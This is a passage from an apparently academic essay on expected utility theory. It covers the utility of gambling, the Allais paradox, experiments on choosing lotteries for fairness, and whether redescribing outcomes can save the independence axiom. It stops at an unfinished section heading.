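Some roulette players bet the same stake, X, on both odd and even on the same spin. The wheel has the numbers 0 to 36, and zero counts as neither. On every other number, the player wins one bet and loses the other, so he breaks even. He therefore has a 1/37 chance of losing 2X and no chance of a gain, which is plainly worse than not betting.

The model can represent him. Let v(x) = x, so that sure sums count at face value, and let u(x) = x + 1, so that any gamble brings a pleasure worth one unit of money. Not betting is worth 0. The double bet is worth

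(1/37)(1 − 2X) + (36/37)(1) = 1 − 2X/37,

which is above zero for any stake below 18.5. With a stake of 1, it is worth about 0.95. The player gives up an average of about five hundredths of a unit for a pleasure worth a whole unit.

### The Allais paradox

A dislike of gambling causes the same problem, and it also explains the best-known objection to the independence axiom. In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais described two pairs of options. The table lists the prizes in a common version, and the last column gives each option's value for a person in Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker's model.

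| Option | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance | Value in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million | 4.62 |
| B | $1 million | $5 million | nothing | 4.49 |
| C | nothing | $1 million | $1 million | 0.48 |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing | 0.59 |

Many people choose A over B because they would hate to lose a certain $1 million. They also choose D over C, because 10% and 11% feel much the same and $5 million is a lot more than $1 million. But A and B have the same prize in the first column, and if we replace that prize with nothing, A becomes C and B becomes D. By independence, the shared prize makes no difference to which option is preferred, so anyone who prefers A to B should prefer C to D.

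To get the values in the last column, Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker assume that the person has $10,000 in the bank and a value function v(x) = ln(x + 10,000) − ln(10,000), which grows more slowly as she gets richer. She dislikes gambling, which takes 5% off the value of every prize in a risky lottery, so u(x) = 0.95v(x). Without this discount, B would have a value of about 4.73 and she would choose it over A. The discount lowers B's value to 4.49 but doesn't change A's, because A involves no risk. C and D are both risky, so the discount lowers their values by the same 5% and their order stays the same.

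Even a discount of 5% can make her refuse a gamble in which she has nothing to lose. Suppose she has $1 million for certain, and someone offers her a free coin toss that will either leave her with the million or raise it to $1.6 million. The toss is worth about 4.61 to her and the sure million is worth 4.62, so she turns down the toss. Surely not everyone who chooses A over B would refuse it, so the model does not explain their choice very well.

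### Giving up transitivity instead

Bleichrodt and Schmidt, in *A Context-Dependent Model of the Gambling Effect*, make a similar criticism. People sometimes choose a dominated option when the dominance is hard to see, but very few do when it is obvious, and the violations in the earlier model are all obvious. In their own model, a person compares two options by the expectation of one utility function, u, if both are risky, and of another, v, if either is a sure thing. Because she uses a single function within each comparison, she never prefers a dominated option, as long as u and v rank outcomes in the same order.

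However, her preferences can now form a cycle. In Bleichrodt and Schmidt's example, u(x) = x and v(x) = √x. P is an even chance of 100 or nothing, Q is an even chance of 81 or 9, and the sure amount is 30.

- She compares P with Q by u. P is worth 50 and Q is worth 45, so she prefers P.
- She compares Q with the sure 30 by v. Q is worth (9 + 3)/2 = 6 and 30 is worth about 5.48, so she prefers Q.
- She compares the sure 30 with P by v. P is worth 10/2 = 5, so she prefers the sure 30.

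Someone could use her cyclic preferences to run a money pump on her. Bleichrodt and Schmidt prove that, in their model, only expected utility maximisers are sure to avoid such cycles, so they offer the model mainly as a description of behaviour. Even that description is open to doubt, because the evidence conflicts. They cite experiments that found cycles of the kind they predict, but Schmidt and Zank (2013), in *Chance Theory*, report that the cycles in the experimental literature run in the opposite direction.

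The model also fails to represent the people this section began with. Not betting is a sure thing, so under the model the roulette player must compare it with his double bet by v alone, and he must therefore prefer not betting. For the same reason, the model requires Ann to prefer the harmless climb to the dangerous one.

Schmidt and Zank's own theory keeps both dominance and transitivity. The person first values the worst outcome of an option by v, as if it were already hers. She then adds the expected utility, by a separate function u, of the possible improvements on it. To preserve dominance, Schmidt and Zank require v to be always at least as steep as u, so an extra pound of sure wealth is worth at least as much as an extra pound of possible improvement.

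It follows that she never likes risk. Suppose she can have either a sure $50 or an even chance of $100 or nothing. If the value of no improvement is set at zero, the gamble is worth v(0) plus half of u(100). Because v is at least as steep as u, going from nothing to a sure $50 adds at least as much value as either the first $50 of improvement or the second. It therefore adds at least their average, which is half of u(100), so the sure $50 is at least as good as the gamble. The same argument works for any gamble and its average payoff, so the theory can represent many cautious people but nobody who prefers a gamble to its average payoff.

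### Thrills that grow with the stakes

The impossibility proof doesn't apply to Schmidt and Zank's theory, even though the theory treats certainty as special. If someone has £50 for certain and then faces a tiny chance of getting only £10, the value can drop suddenly, because she can now count on only £10. Stochastic dominance allows this drop. It forbids a sudden rise when something worse becomes possible, as with the roulette player, and a sudden drop when something better becomes possible, as with the woman who refuses the free coin toss. Both forbidden jumps occur in Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker's model because the pleasure or pain of gambling doesn't fade away as the risk becomes very small.

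A smoother formula doesn't always remove the problem. In *Utility of gambling II*, Luce, Ng and colleagues (2008) add a term based on entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a result is, to a weighted sum of utilities. Their formula accommodates the Allais paradox. Entropy changes smoothly with the probabilities, but it doesn't depend on the size of the prizes. A bonus for entropy alone would therefore be as large for a coin toss between £100 and £99.99 as for one between £100 and nothing. Someone who enjoyed it would prefer the first toss to a sure £100.

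It is more realistic to suppose that the thrill depends on how much is at stake. Suppose a lottery gives a larger sum y with probability p and a smaller sum x otherwise, and that its value to someone is

x + (y − x)[p + c·p(1 − p)],

where c is a number between 0 and 1. Without the term containing c, this is just the average payoff. The thrill is c(y − x)p(1 − p). It is zero when either prize is certain, largest when the odds are even, and proportional to the difference between the prizes.

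This person obeys stochastic dominance. Raising p by a small amount changes the value at the rate (y − x)[1 + c(1 − 2p)], which is positive as long as c is below 1. Raising either prize also makes the lottery better. (With more than two prizes, the thrill can be c times half the average gap between two independent draws from the lottery, and dominance still holds.)

If c is 0.5, she values a coin toss for £100 or nothing at £62.50, so she prefers it to a sure £60. In roulette, a £1 bet on odd is worth about 22p to her, so she takes it. But betting £1 on odd and £1 on even on the same spin is worth about minus 3p to her, so she never does that.

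She still violates independence. She finds a sure £62.50 exactly as good as the toss for £100, so by independence she should find them equally good when each is mixed half and half with nothing. But the first mixture is a one-in-two chance of £62.50, worth about £39 to her, and the second is a one-in-four chance of £100, worth about £34.

Her choices also do not prove that she feels a thrill. The bracketed part of the formula works like a weight on the better prize, and at even odds that weight is 0.625. Someone who got no pleasure from gambling, but gave the better prize more weight than its probability, would make the same choices.

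Ann's taste for danger violates dominance, though a taste for gambling doesn't have to. For her, y is reaching the summit safely and x is death. As long as c is below 1, the danger of any extra risk outweighs the thrill, and the harmless climb is best. For a 1% risk of death to be best, c has to be about 1.02, so that the thrill of a very small extra risk slightly outweighs the danger.

### Is the thrill part of what she gets?

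The roulette player can deny that he has chosen anything worse. Someone who pays £10 to see a film doesn't violate dominance, because she gets to see the film in return. Similarly, the roulette player loses a little money on average in return for an exciting spin of the wheel. If the excitement is part of what he gets, then breaking even after a spin is a better outcome than having the same money and no spin, so declining to bet no longer dominates the double bet. The proof then also fails at its first step, because getting x from a lottery is no longer the same outcome as getting x for certain.

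Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker partly accept this. They mention people with concrete reasons for treating risky options differently. One person may have to sign a contract before taking a gamble, and another may want to settle her plans and forget about small, uncertain profits. They write that such people violate stochastic dominance "defined in a narrow sense".

The reply works well for the roulette player, whose excitement is an experience he has while the wheel spins. It is less convincing for Ann, because the simulator would give her the same experience and she places little value on it. To rank her climbs without violating dominance, we would have to describe one outcome as reaching the summit when there was a real chance of death, and another as reaching it when there was none. Stefánsson and Bradley object that this saves the theory only formally, since the chance of death is still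 the only reason one summit is worth more than the other. They would rather explicitly count the chances among the things Ann cares about.

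## Do people have such preferences?

Many people do choose a lottery over every outcome it could lead to, at least when somebody else's interests are at stake. Kircher, Ludwig and Sandroni (2009), in *Fairness*, tested this at a laboratory in Munich, mainly on students. They put 92 people into anonymous pairs and gave one member of each pair three options:

- take €7.50, and the other person gets nothing
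- take €5, and the other person gets €5 too
- let the computer pick one of these two at random, with equal odds.

Expected utility theory rules out preferring the random option to both of the others, and Kircher and colleagues point out that most rival theories do too.

To find out whether people simply like randomising, they offered 48 others a similar choice about a coffee mug with some teabags. These people could take €7.50, or €5 and the mug, or let the computer pick. Another 60 people could keep €1, donate it to the German Red Cross, or randomise. (The published percentages in the first row of the table add up to slightly more than 100.)

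| What the money could buy | People choosing | Kept the money | Randomised | Gave up the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €5 for another participant | 46 | 46% | 28% | 28% |
| A mug with tea | 48 | 54% | 6% | 40% |
| A €1 donation to the Red Cross | 60 | 52% | 25% | 23% |

Thirteen people randomised when the money could go to another participant, but only three did so for the mug. If people were equally likely to randomise in both situations, a difference this large would occur less than 1% of the time. In further sessions with other terms for the mug, no more than 10% randomised.

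Confusion is therefore an unlikely explanation, because confused people should have randomised over the mug too. The people who randomised were also less likely to violate independence in a hypothetical version of the Allais choices. Only one of the thirteen did, compared with about 35% of participants overall.

Ties are also an unlikely explanation. It would be a strange coincidence if more than a quarter of the participants found keeping the money exactly as good as sharing it. The mug divided people about as evenly as the other person's €5 did, so near-ties should have been about as common in the choice about the mug.

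### The mother with one candy

Kircher and colleagues also gave their participants a version of the parent's problem. They asked 56 people to imagine being a mother with two children and one candy, and about 95% chose to toss a coin. To try to break the tie, they told another 101 people that the candy was green and that one child liked green candies while the other liked red ones. In this group, 67% chose to toss a coin, and the rest gave the candy to the child who liked green.

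The drop from 95% to 67% suggests that some people use the toss only to break ties. But most people in the second group seemed willing to risk giving the candy to the child who would enjoy it less. The candy was imaginary, though, and some of them may have thought a child who prefers red would be nearly as happy with green.

### Equal chances or a compromise?

The experiment with real money is weaker evidence for a preference like the parent's than it seems. Anyone who wanted equality could have guaranteed it by taking €5 and giving the other person €5. Randomising produced less equality, because the person choosing always got at least €5 while the other person had an even chance of €5 or nothing.

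It seems more likely that those who randomised wanted a compromise between generosity and self-interest. Compared with keeping the money, randomising on average cost them €1.25 and gave the other person €2.50, half of what sharing would have cost and given. The Red Cross choices fit this explanation too. Few people would think a charity has a claim to an equal chance of their euro, yet a quarter of participants randomised. A strict preference for such a compromise still violates independence, but it isn't a preference for equal chances.

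Another possible motive, which Kircher and colleagues mention, is avoiding responsibility. Someone who lets the computer decide has an even chance of getting €7.50 without having chosen to leave the other person with nothing. The pairs were anonymous, but the other person found out which option their partner had picked, so some people may have wanted to look less selfish. In a later version of the experiment, the tendency to randomise remained whether or not the other person knew about the choice. That counts against reputation as the motive, but people can feel guilty even about choices that nobody else knows about.

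The cost of €1.25 also bought the other person a better prospect, so it doesn't measure how much people value the lottery itself. An experimenter could measure that by adding a risk that nobody gets anything, as in Critch's example of the car, and seeing how large the risk could become before people stopped choosing the lottery.

### Dividing the chances of a prize

Some experimenters have let people divide the chances of a single prize, which is closer to the case of the car. They call this a probabilistic dictator game, because one person decides and the others have to accept the decision. Karni, Salmon and Sopher (2008), in *Individual sense of fairness*, ran one with 135 students from two colleges in Pasadena. The students played in groups of three, for a prize of $15. In each group, person A used a slider to choose everyone's chances from a limited range. In one of the tasks, the ends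 of the range were:

| | A's chance | B's chance | C's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best for A | 70% | 5% | 25% |
| Worst for A | 60% | 35% | 5% |

A selfish person stays at the first end. An expected utility maximiser who cares about the others may prefer the second end, but she has no reason to stop in between unless all the points are equally good to her, because expected utility changes in a straight line along the range. Someone who wants B and C to have equal chances should stop 40% of the way along, where A has a 66% chance and the other two have 17% each. This lowers A's chance of winning the $15 prize by four percentage points, which costs A 60 cents on average. The 60 cents comes closer to a price for fairness than the €1.25 in Munich, because B and C's combined chance rises by only four points and the main effect is to make their chances equal.

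Karni and colleagues also let only the first of each A's six choices determine who won the money. If all six had counted, A could have been fair without giving anything up, by favouring B in one choice and C in another so that the differences cancelled out. Kircher and colleagues summarise the result by saying that a substantial fraction of people gave up some of their own chance of winning to make the procedure fairer.

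In *Social Preferences under Risk*, Saito (2013) cites other experiments in which a considerable number of people chose equal chances, including Bohnet and colleagues (2008) and Bolton and Ockenfels (2010), and uses them to support a formal model of fairness. But in an experiment by Krawczyk and Le Lec that Kircher and colleagues describe, most of those who gave the other person some chance gave only a small one.

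*Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences* (Feldman and López Vargas, 2023) reports the most detailed measurements, from an online experiment with 158 people at a university in Lima. Each participant made 28 choices about how to divide the probability between two outcomes, one better for herself and the other better for an anonymous partner. For example, one outcome might give her 85 units of money and her partner 5, while the other gave her 5 and her partner 85. Splitting the chances evenly would lower her average payoff from 85 to 45 and raise her partner's from 5 to 45.

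This experiment's 28 choices rule out ties much more firmly than the Munich experiment could. The choices differed in how much the partner gained for each unit the participant lost. An expected utility maximiser should make sure of the outcome that is better for her when this rate is low, and of the one that is better for her partner when it is high. She might be indifferent at the point where she switches, but Feldman and López Vargas designed the choices so that this could happen at most four times. Yet almost 70% of participants chose an intermediate probability at least five times, and about 60% did so in at least half of their choices. On a stricter statistical test, at least 53% consistently violated expected utility theory. Earlier experiments had put the share at about a third. Feldman and López Vargas think this was too low because those experiments offered too few choices.

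Carelessness is harder to rule out, because someone who gives the task little thought will probably also stop somewhere in the middle of the range. Of the 158 participants, 40 failed a consistency check on their answers to other tasks, and Feldman and López Vargas excluded them only when fitting their own model. But people gave their partner a higher chance when the partner had more to gain, and purely random answers wouldn't show this pattern. When the partner gained two units for every unit the participant lost, participants gave the partner's better outcome an average chance of 25%. I think this is good evidence that many people want to improve another person's prospects without giving up all of their own, but weaker evidence that they want the chances to be equal.

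### Following a rule

A person may also divide chances equally because she follows a rule, without comparing the value of different lotteries. In *When Fair Isn't Fair*, Andreoni, Aydin and colleagues (2020) compared choices made before and after some of the uncertainty was resolved. In some tasks, people divided lottery tickets between two others. Beforehand, they tended to even out the total number of tickets each person had. Afterwards, they tended to split the tickets under their own control equally, even when this left the totals unequal. The most common pattern was to choose the option that was fair ex ante (in people's chances before the uncertainty was resolved) and then switch to the one that was fair ex post (in what people ended up with).

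If these people had a fixed aim but were failing to stick to it, they might want to bind themselves in advance. So Andreoni and colleagues looked at what people planned to do in each eventuality and whether they wanted to commit themselves. People differed, but the most common attitude seemed to be a stable preference for applying naive rules of conduct. One such rule would be "Split equally whatever you are asked to split." If someone follows that rule, her choice of equal chances is weak evidence of how much she values them, and she may have no settled value for a theory to represent.

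### Choices between gambles

There is less evidence about a taste for risk itself. Honda and Sun (2024), in *Non-Allais Paradox and Context-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, start with an example of two gambles that each have a 90% chance of paying $0. The first also has a 10% chance of paying $150, while the second has a 5% chance of paying $100 and a 5% chance of paying $200. Someone might choose the second, riskier gamble because she will probably get nothing either way. But if the $0 becomes $90 in both, she may prefer the safer one because she is now sure of a decent sum. That switch violates independence, as in the Allais paradox, because only a prize shared by both gambles has changed.

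They tested this with smaller sums on 150 people recruited online. Each person saw ten pairs of gambles in which only the shared worst prize varied, from nothing to about $4, and 78 people (52%) switched from one type of gamble to the other. In another ten pairs, the worst prize stayed at nothing and its probability varied, and 92 people (61%) switched. An expected utility maximiser would not switch in either set, and only 44 people fit that pattern.

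The format may have encouraged switching. Participants had to mark a single point in the list where their preference changed, if it did, so someone who marked a point at random would usually have counted as a switcher. Honda and Sun reply that 82% of those who switched in the first set of answers also switched in the second, compared with 39% of the others. But a group of participants who clicked at random in both sets would produce the same relationship. Honda and Sun also cite pilot sessions, in some of which people could switch as often as they liked.

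Even if the switches were deliberate, they suggest that people's caution depends on how likely they are to be disappointed, not that they enjoy gambling. All the options were risky, whereas a utility of gambling should show up when people compare a gamble with a sure thing. The reversal Bleichrodt and Pinto found, between death and a severely impaired state of health, does involve this comparison. But nobody would explain it by the pleasure of gambling, and people may struggle to say consistently which of two terrible outcomes is worse.

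In a study by Gneezy, List and Wu (2006), people valued a lottery below its worst prize, which seems to show a strong dislike of gambling. Kircher and colleagues note that two later papers dispute this finding, one of which mentions "participants' comprehension" in its title. Some evidence also suggests that people sometimes like randomness. *Deliberately Stochastic* cites two earlier experiments to support the idea that people can prefer a mixture of two gambles to either gamble alone. However, Kircher and colleagues say that most violations of this kind, outside social settings, occur because people don't treat a two-stage lottery as equivalent to the matching one-stage lottery.

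None of these experiments tests a preference like Ann's, and no experimenter could offer people a 1% risk of death. Climbers and gamblers do take avoidable risks, but it is hard to tell from their behaviour whether they want the risk, the excitement or the challenge. Gamblers may also misjudge their chances.

### Common preferences and rational ones

These preferences may be irrational even if they are common, just as a wrong answer to a question about probability is still wrong when half of a class gives it. A rare preference may also be reasonable. Experiments can help by ruling out explanations that would discredit a preference. For example, if people tossed coins only because they had misunderstood the options, their choices would be no reason to revise a theory of rational choice. The results for the mug make such a misunderstanding unlikely in the Munich experiment.

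It would be more relevant to explain the conflict to people and ask whether they wanted to change their minds, as Savage did when he noticed a cycle in his own preferences. If most people still preferred the toss after seeing the four-step argument against it, we would know that their preference was not an oversight. A defender of independence could say they were wrong, but would need an argument that did more than repeat the axiom.

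The participants also may not have violated the theory at all. The experimenters described the outcomes only as sums of money for each person. Suppose a participant in Munich thinks it worse to choose to leave a stranger with nothing than for the stranger to end up with nothing by chance. If we count these as two different outcomes, he can randomise and still maximise expected utility. We can't tell from his choice alone which description of the outcomes is right.

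## Can the conflict be removed by describing outcomes more fully?

The parent's preference fits expected utility theory as soon as we stop treating "the son has the car" as a single outcome. Suppose she has these utilities:

- the son gets the car after a coin toss: 10.1
- the daughter gets the car after a coin toss: 10.1
- the son gets the car because his mother picked him: 10
- the daughter gets the car because her mother picked her: 10.

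The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10.1 + 0.5 × 10.1 = 10.1. Picking either child has an expected utility of 10, so she should toss the coin. The four-step argument against her no longer works, because the toss is no longer a mixture of the outcomes she would get by picking. State dominance doesn't rule out her preference either, because tossing the coin and picking the son now lead to different outcomes if the coin lands heads.

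Describing outcomes more fully is called redescription. In *VNM expected utility theory*, Critch calls it the most natural fix within the theory, and Verbeek, in *Consequentialism, rationality and the relevant description of outcomes*, considers using it to accommodate Machina's mother. The move may be legitimate. Savage let a consequence be anything that may happen to the person, and the philosopher Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, argues that we have no reason to treat a list of material goods as the correct description by default. On one view he finds natural, the outcome of an act includes everything that would be the case if the person chose it. The outcome would then include how she chose and which coin she used.

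### A coin toss need not be fair

The four utilities above are flawed because they don't distinguish a fair coin from a biased one. If the son wins on heads and the coin has a 99% chance of landing heads, the daughter has only a 1% chance, yet tossing the coin still scores 10.1.

The problem gets worse if the parent slightly prefers giving the car to her son. If we add 0.1 to the value of both of his outcomes, a toss that gives him the car with probability p is worth 10.1 + 0.1p. A fair toss is worth 10.15 and the 99-to-1 coin is worth 10.199, so she prefers the biased coin. A coin with a 99.9% chance of heads is better still. But a coin that is certain to land heads is the same as picking him, which is worth only 10.1. She therefore wants a coin as biased as possible without making the result certain, the opposite of what she set out to achieve.

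We could write "after a fair toss" instead, but then we need to know what makes a toss fair. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015) make this point in *Counterfactual Desirability* with the example of a hospital that has one kidney and two patients with equal claims to it. They think anyone who labels one outcome fair and the other unfair must also explain what about the lottery makes the difference. In the car example, the difference is the odds. A fair coin and a biased coin can both land heads and give the same child the same car, so the description of the outcome has to include the chances.

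The outcomes then become "the son gets the car, having had chance p of getting it" and the same for the daughter, with a separate outcome for every p. One utility function that suits the parent gives both outcomes of a lottery the value

10 + 0.4p(1 − p),

where p is the son's chance. The value is 10 when she picks a child, 10.1 for a fair coin, 10.075 when one child has three chances in four, and about 10.004 for the 99-to-1 coin. This is the probability-dependent utility u(x, p) again, with p moved into the name of the outcome.

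Covering every p also avoids a fault that Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, find in many redescriptions. A common defence of the Allais choices adds regret to the outcome of someone who gives up a certain prize and wins nothing. But someone who takes the certain prize may also feel regret if she learns that the gamble would have paid five times as much. The defence usually leaves out this second regret, though its conclusion may depend on which regret is larger.

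Describing an outcome more fully usually stops its value from depending on probabilities. In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, Broome (1990) takes one of Savage's examples of a consequence, a refreshing swim with friends. Its value depends on how likely the swimmer is to get cramp, and the value of a swim with cramp depends on how likely she is to drown. We can remove the first dependence by splitting the swim into one with cramp and one without, and we can keep splitting until each outcome is a complete possible world. But even after we have described everything that happens to the two children, the parent still cares about the odds. We can only record this by including a probability in the description of the outcome, which causes trouble for the theorem.

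### Lotteries that nobody could run

Adding outcomes also adds lotteries that the parent has to rank, and some of these are impossible. One gives the outcome "the son wins the car in a fair toss" with probability 1, but if he was certain to get the car, the toss was not fair. A lottery that gives a 90% chance of "the son wins a fair toss" and a 10% chance of "the daughter wins a fair toss" is also impossible, because a fair toss gives each child a 50% chance.

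Hardly any of the new lotteries are possible. For each p, the only possible one gives the son the car with probability p and describes his chance correctly. Mixing two of these doesn't produce another possible lottery. If we mix the fair toss half and half with picking the son, his overall chance is three in four, but every outcome in the mixture wrongly describes it as one half or 1.

Independence applies to comparisons between mixtures, and once the outcomes are described more fully, there are no such comparisons among the lotteries that could really happen. The parent therefore satisfies the axiom only vacuously. Baccelli and Mongin make the same criticism of the regret defence of Allais, and they would prefer a redescription under which the axiom implied the disputed preference.

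The theorem's proof uses the impossible lotteries. To find the utility of "the son wins a fair toss" the way we found the banana's, we would have to offer the parent that outcome for certain, but a toss the son is certain to win isn't fair.

She might still be able to form a preference about it. Suppose she is away from home, and her sister phones to say that she tossed a fair coin and the son won. The parent is now certain that he won a fair toss, and she may be more pleased than if her sister had simply picked him. But this is an attitude to news about a toss that has already happened. She can't choose that outcome beforehand, because any way of making sure of it would make the toss unfair. (The theory of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, which comes up later, starts from attitudes to news of this sort.)

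### The rectangular field assumption

Savage's theory has a similar problem, because his theorem requires the person to rank every possible assignment of outcomes to states. Broome later named this the rectangular field assumption. It implies that for each outcome there is a constant act, which produces that outcome whatever happens. If "the son wins a fair toss" is one of the parent's outcomes, she has to rank both of these acts:

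| Act | If heads | If tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Son wins a fair toss | Daughter wins a fair toss |
| Constant act | Son wins a fair toss | Son wins a fair toss |

Under the constant act, the son gets the car however the coin lands, so he can't have won it in a fair toss.

Constant acts are a problem even when nobody cares about fairness. Gaifman and Liu (2015), in *Context-Dependent Utilities*, point out that Savage's derivation of utilities relies on them, although he never lists them among his postulates. In Savage's own first example, a man has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten. One of the outcomes is a six-egg omelet, so there must be an act that produces a good six-egg omelet even if the sixth egg is rotten. Gaifman and Liu call such acts "miraculous". Broome gives the example of a gamble that brings fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. No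 coin can do that, so a person has to imagine being offered the gamble in order to rank it. *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* gives a similar example, in which a coin toss controls whether there is a nuclear attack.

The parent's impossible lotteries are worse than lotteries in which a coin controls the weather. Such a coin would only break the laws of nature, so we can still imagine it and say whether we would like to bet on it. The parent can't imagine a fair toss that the son is certain to win, because it is a contradiction.

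Philosophers disagree about how much this matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* says that some people, such as James Joyce, regard nonsensical acts as the main problem with Savage's result. The main entry, *Decision Theory*, mentions James Dreier's argument that the issue is not so important.

According to the entry, two things that Savage needs conflict. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so the outcome "I drink lemonade" has no fixed value until we add the weather. But if the outcome is "I drink lemonade in hot weather", the rectangular field assumption requires an act that produces it when the weather is cold. In general, the more detail we add to make the axioms plausible, the more nonsensical acts we create. Broome recommended including fairness and regret in the descriptions of outcomes, and according to Bradley and Stefánsson,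 he noticed himself that this conflicts with the rectangular field assumption.

Gaifman and Liu offer a partial solution that needs only two constant acts, one better than the other. To measure an act that falls between them, we look for an event that makes the person indifferent between that act and a gamble that gives the better constant act if the event happens and the worse one if it doesn't. The act's utility is the probability of that event. This solves the problem in the omelet example, because nobody has to imagine a good omelet made with a rotten egg.

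This approach helps the parent less, because Gaifman and Liu still build new acts by cutting and pasting, using the results of one act if an event happens and the results of another if it doesn't. Suppose we paste together the heads half of the fair toss and the tails half of an act in which nobody gets a car. The outcome on heads is described as the son winning a toss in which his sister had an equal chance, but she now gets nothing on tails either, so she never had a chance. The sure-thing principle relies on the same cutting and pasting, so a theory that keeps the principle in full can't easily avoid this contradiction.

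### Her choices do not fix the new utilities

We assigned a utility of 10.1 to each child's winning a fair toss, but 10.2 for the son and 10.0 for the daughter would represent the same preferences. The fair toss is the only possible lottery that contains either outcome, and it always contains both with equal probability, so only their average matters. Even 20.2 and 0 would work, because they also average 10.1.

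The same is true at other odds. If the son has three chances in four, we can add 0.1 to the utility of his winning, as long as we subtract 0.3 from the utility of his sister's winning, because 0.75 × 0.1 − 0.25 × 0.3 = 0. The general rule is that we can add any amounts a(x, p) to the utilities in a lottery, provided that they average to zero within that lottery:

Σ p(x)a(x, p) = 0.

The value of the lottery, Σ p(x)u(x, p), then stays the same. If we do this separately for each lottery, no ranking changes.

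In the standard theory this freedom doesn't exist. The amount added to the utility of a banana would have to be the same in every lottery, including the one that gives a banana for certain. In that lottery the average is just the amount itself, so the amount has to be zero. The certain lottery therefore fixes the utility of the banana, but no lottery can give "the son wins a fair toss" for certain.

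We therefore can't learn from the parent's choices how much a fair chance adds to the value of her son's having the car. If the utilities are 10.1 and 10.1, a fair toss improves both results by 0.1. If they are 10.4 and 9.8, it makes the son's having the car better and the daughter's having it worse. Both pairs of utilities lead to the same choices. The equal numbers look more natural because she doesn't mind which child wins, but we know that from what she tells us. We couldn't test it by offering to reverse the result after the coin had landed, because a reversed result would no longer be the result of a fair toss.

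Her choices about the car don't even fix the average. Without mixtures, we can observe only how she ranks the lotteries, and a value of 50 for the fair toss would put it above picking just as well as 10.1 would. We could narrow this down by comparing the toss with outcomes whose value doesn't depend on the chances. For example, if she found the fair toss exactly as good as a 70% chance of some sum of money, we could place it on the scale of her utilities for money. That would give us a number for the whole toss, but it wouldn't tell us how to divide that number between the two results.

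### When there are two coins

A defender of the theorem could reply that we can still mix the parent's lotteries by running them in two stages. Suppose she tosses a coin. If it lands heads, she tosses a second coin to decide which child gets the car, and if it lands tails, her son gets it. At the start, her son has a 3/4 chance of getting the car. After the first toss, his chance is either 1/2 or 1. We have to specify in the description which of these chances counts, and the value of the plan depends on which one we choose.

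| Plan | Son's chance at the start | Value by chances at the start | Value by chances after the first stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First coin: second toss or son | ¾ | 10.075 | 10.05 |
| First coin: second toss or daughter | ¼ | 10.075 | 10.05 |
| First coin: son or daughter | ½ | 10.1 | 10 |

If the chances at the start count, the two-coin plan in the first row is exactly as good as drawing one ball from an urn with three balls for the son and one for the daughter. That agrees with the rule about two-stage lotteries, but the old conflict returns. The parent prefers a fair toss to picking her son. By independence, if we mix each of these half and half with picking her daughter, she should prefer the mixture containing the toss. These mixtures are the plans in the second and third rows, and she ranks them the other way round, at 10.075 and 10.1. A defender of the theorem has to say that the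 plans are not really mixtures of the fair toss, the son and the daughter, but then the axiom again has no options to compare.

Suppose that the chances after the first stage count. The fair toss keeps its value of 10.1 inside a larger plan, as a banana keeps its value of 0.75, and independence holds. We can also apply the theorem, as long as we treat a whole toss as a single prize and don't divide its value between the two children. But in the third row, the parent tosses one coin and gives the car to her son if it lands heads and to her daughter if it lands tails. This is the fair toss she wanted, yet on this reading it is worth no more than picking. She would need a reason to count a coin as "the toss" in one plan and as "the first stage" in another, although she does the same thing with it in both. This reading also breaks the rule about two-stage lotteries, since the two-coin plan is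 worth 10.05 and the single draw from the urn is still worth 10.075.

Intuitions about fairness don't clearly favour either answer. Suppose the first coin only decides which of two biased coins she tosses next, one favouring her son by 99 to 1 and the other favouring her daughter by the same odds. If we judge by the chances after the first stage, this procedure has a value of about 10.004, hardly better than picking. Yet most people would probably find it about as fair as a single toss, which suggests that the chances at the start matter. But then we have to decide when the start was. If we go back far enough, Harsanyi's lottery of birth gave both children the same chance of being born first, so giving the car to the firstborn would be as fair as tossing a coin.

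Philosophers also disagree about the timing of fair lotteries. Gerard Vong criticizes an account by Broome on which the lottery takes place all at once. Vong thinks that when a case extends over time, a fair lottery must also be spread over time. Le Blevennec (2023) responds to Vong in *Fairness and Chance in Diachronic Lotteries*.

The parent could avoid choosing between the two answers by including the whole history in each outcome's description, with everybody's chances at every stage. She could then value each plan however she liked. But the two-coin plan would have outcomes that occur in no other plan, so mixing would again be impossible and the utilities of those outcomes would be as unconstrained as before.

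### A formula without its theorem

If the parent decides that 10 + 0.4p(1 − p) describes how much she cares about equal chances, she can still use it to compare a 60-40 coin with an 80-20 coin without ever contradicting herself. She can also keep using the ordinary theory for choices where the chances don't matter to her in themselves, such as how much to insure the car for.

She can no longer use the theorem to argue for taking an average. Both results of a fair toss have a utility of 10.1, so the average, the minimum and the maximum are all 10.1. She would make the same choices about the car if she ranked lotteries by their worst result or by their best.

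Critch accepts that including the chances in the outcomes undermines the theorem. He points to Bolker's theory, which lets the source of the randomness matter to the person but determines utilities less precisely. Anyone who keeps the original theory and describes outcomes this way needs a separate reason to multiply the utilities by the probabilities and add them up.

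## Does redescription make the theory empty?

Putting the chances into the outcome makes the parent's preference fit expected utility theory, but it works just as well for preferences that nobody would defend. Suppose another parent likes prime numbers. She prefers a coin that gives her son a 53% chance of the car and her daughter a 47% chance to a fair coin, because 53 and 47 are prime and 50 is not. She would be equally happy with a coin that favours her son by 97 to 3. These utilities represent her:

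| Son's chance | Daughter's chance | Utility of either child's getting the car with these chances |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | 47% | 1 |
| 97% | 3% | 1 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 |
| 100% | 0% | 0 |

The 97-to-3 coin has an expected utility of 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 1 = 1, and the fair coin has an expected utility of 0. She therefore maximises expected utility by tossing the 97-to-3 coin.

### Any ranking fits

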